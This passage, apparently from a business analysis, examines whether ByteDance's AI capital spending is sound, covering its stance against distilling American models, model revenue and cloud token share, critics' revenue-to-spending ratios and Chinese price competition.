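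A company that lags in AI coding misses out on substantial revenue. Coding and video generation have been two of the AI industry's strongest sources of revenue over the past year, according to Cheng in *China’s Z.ai reaches USD 1 billion in ARR after 15-fold growth*. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of $1 billion within six months of its launch.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told an internal meeting in July that the company would not train its models on the outputs of leading American ones, a shortcut known as *distillation*, even if domestic rivals pulled ahead in the short term. Dong doesn't give Zhang's reasons. One may be that distillation would make ByteDance dependent on another company's next release. ByteDance also has a large American business and more to lose than Moonshot or DeepSeek from a dispute over copying.

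ByteDance's rule against distillation probably makes its AI more expensive, since its researchers have to run experiments to learn some of what they could get from distillation. The rule is also a flattering explanation for weak results, and outsiders can't tell how much of the lag comes from refusing to distil and how much from ordinary mistakes.

### Whether the spending is sound

Rapid growth in demand is the strongest point in ByteDance's favour. Its July revenue from models was about 18 times IDC's figure for Volcano Engine's average monthly revenue from models in 2025, although IDC may have used a narrower definition. Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of the tokens that customers used through China's public clouds in 2025. If companies are only beginning to use AI, the market leader has good reason to keep buying servers. Chief executive Liang Rubo told customers in June that AI was the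 most important thing ByteDance was doing and that model access was becoming one of its basic businesses, according to 李.

ByteDance can also wait longer for a return on its AI spending. It still made a $20 billion profit in six months, while Moonshot and Z.ai depend on investors. And it can use its servers to improve Douyin even if its models don't attract customers, which a company that only develops models can't do.

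Critics of Chinese AI spending point out that companies are earning back very little of the money. Rhodium Group writes that revenues fall far short of the industry's spending plans, and that the businesses funding those plans depend on Chinese households, whose spending is growing more slowly. Revenue from AI models covers less than 8% of this year's spending, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff article. It quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who told the New York Times that the companies seem to be "running on a treadmill that's speeding up and getting harder to run".

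The 8% is a poor measure of whether the spending pays. It divides $10.7 billion of revenue by $139 billion of capital expenditure, which compares one year's sales with the cost of equipment that should last for several years. It also leaves out much of the revenue the equipment generates. Alibaba alone sold $7.1 billion of AI cloud and computing services in the second quarter, according to 张. At a yearly rate, that is more than twice the revenue of all seven developers in Rhodium's total. The same calculation for ByteDance gives 13% for the $30 billion plan and 6% for the $70 billion one, and these figures have the same faults.

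Prices are a more serious worry. Chinese companies often charge 10% to 20% of what foreign rivals charge for model access, according to the UBS estimates in TechNode. UBS sees this as a possible commercial advantage, since Chinese models may also cost only a tenth as much to train. But low prices help ByteDance only if its costs are low too, and it is paying more for memory and designing chips that it can't yet use. If rivals' free models keep prices down, ByteDance could sell many more tokens without earning much more.

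The $30 billion plan therefore looks reasonable for a company of ByteDance's size. It would break even if model revenue tripled at a 50% margin, or if AI added a few per cent to advertising and shopping revenue. Spending $70 billion in one year would be much riskier, because ByteDance would need about $24 billion more in yearly revenue from AI to cover the depreciation, six times what its models were earning in July.
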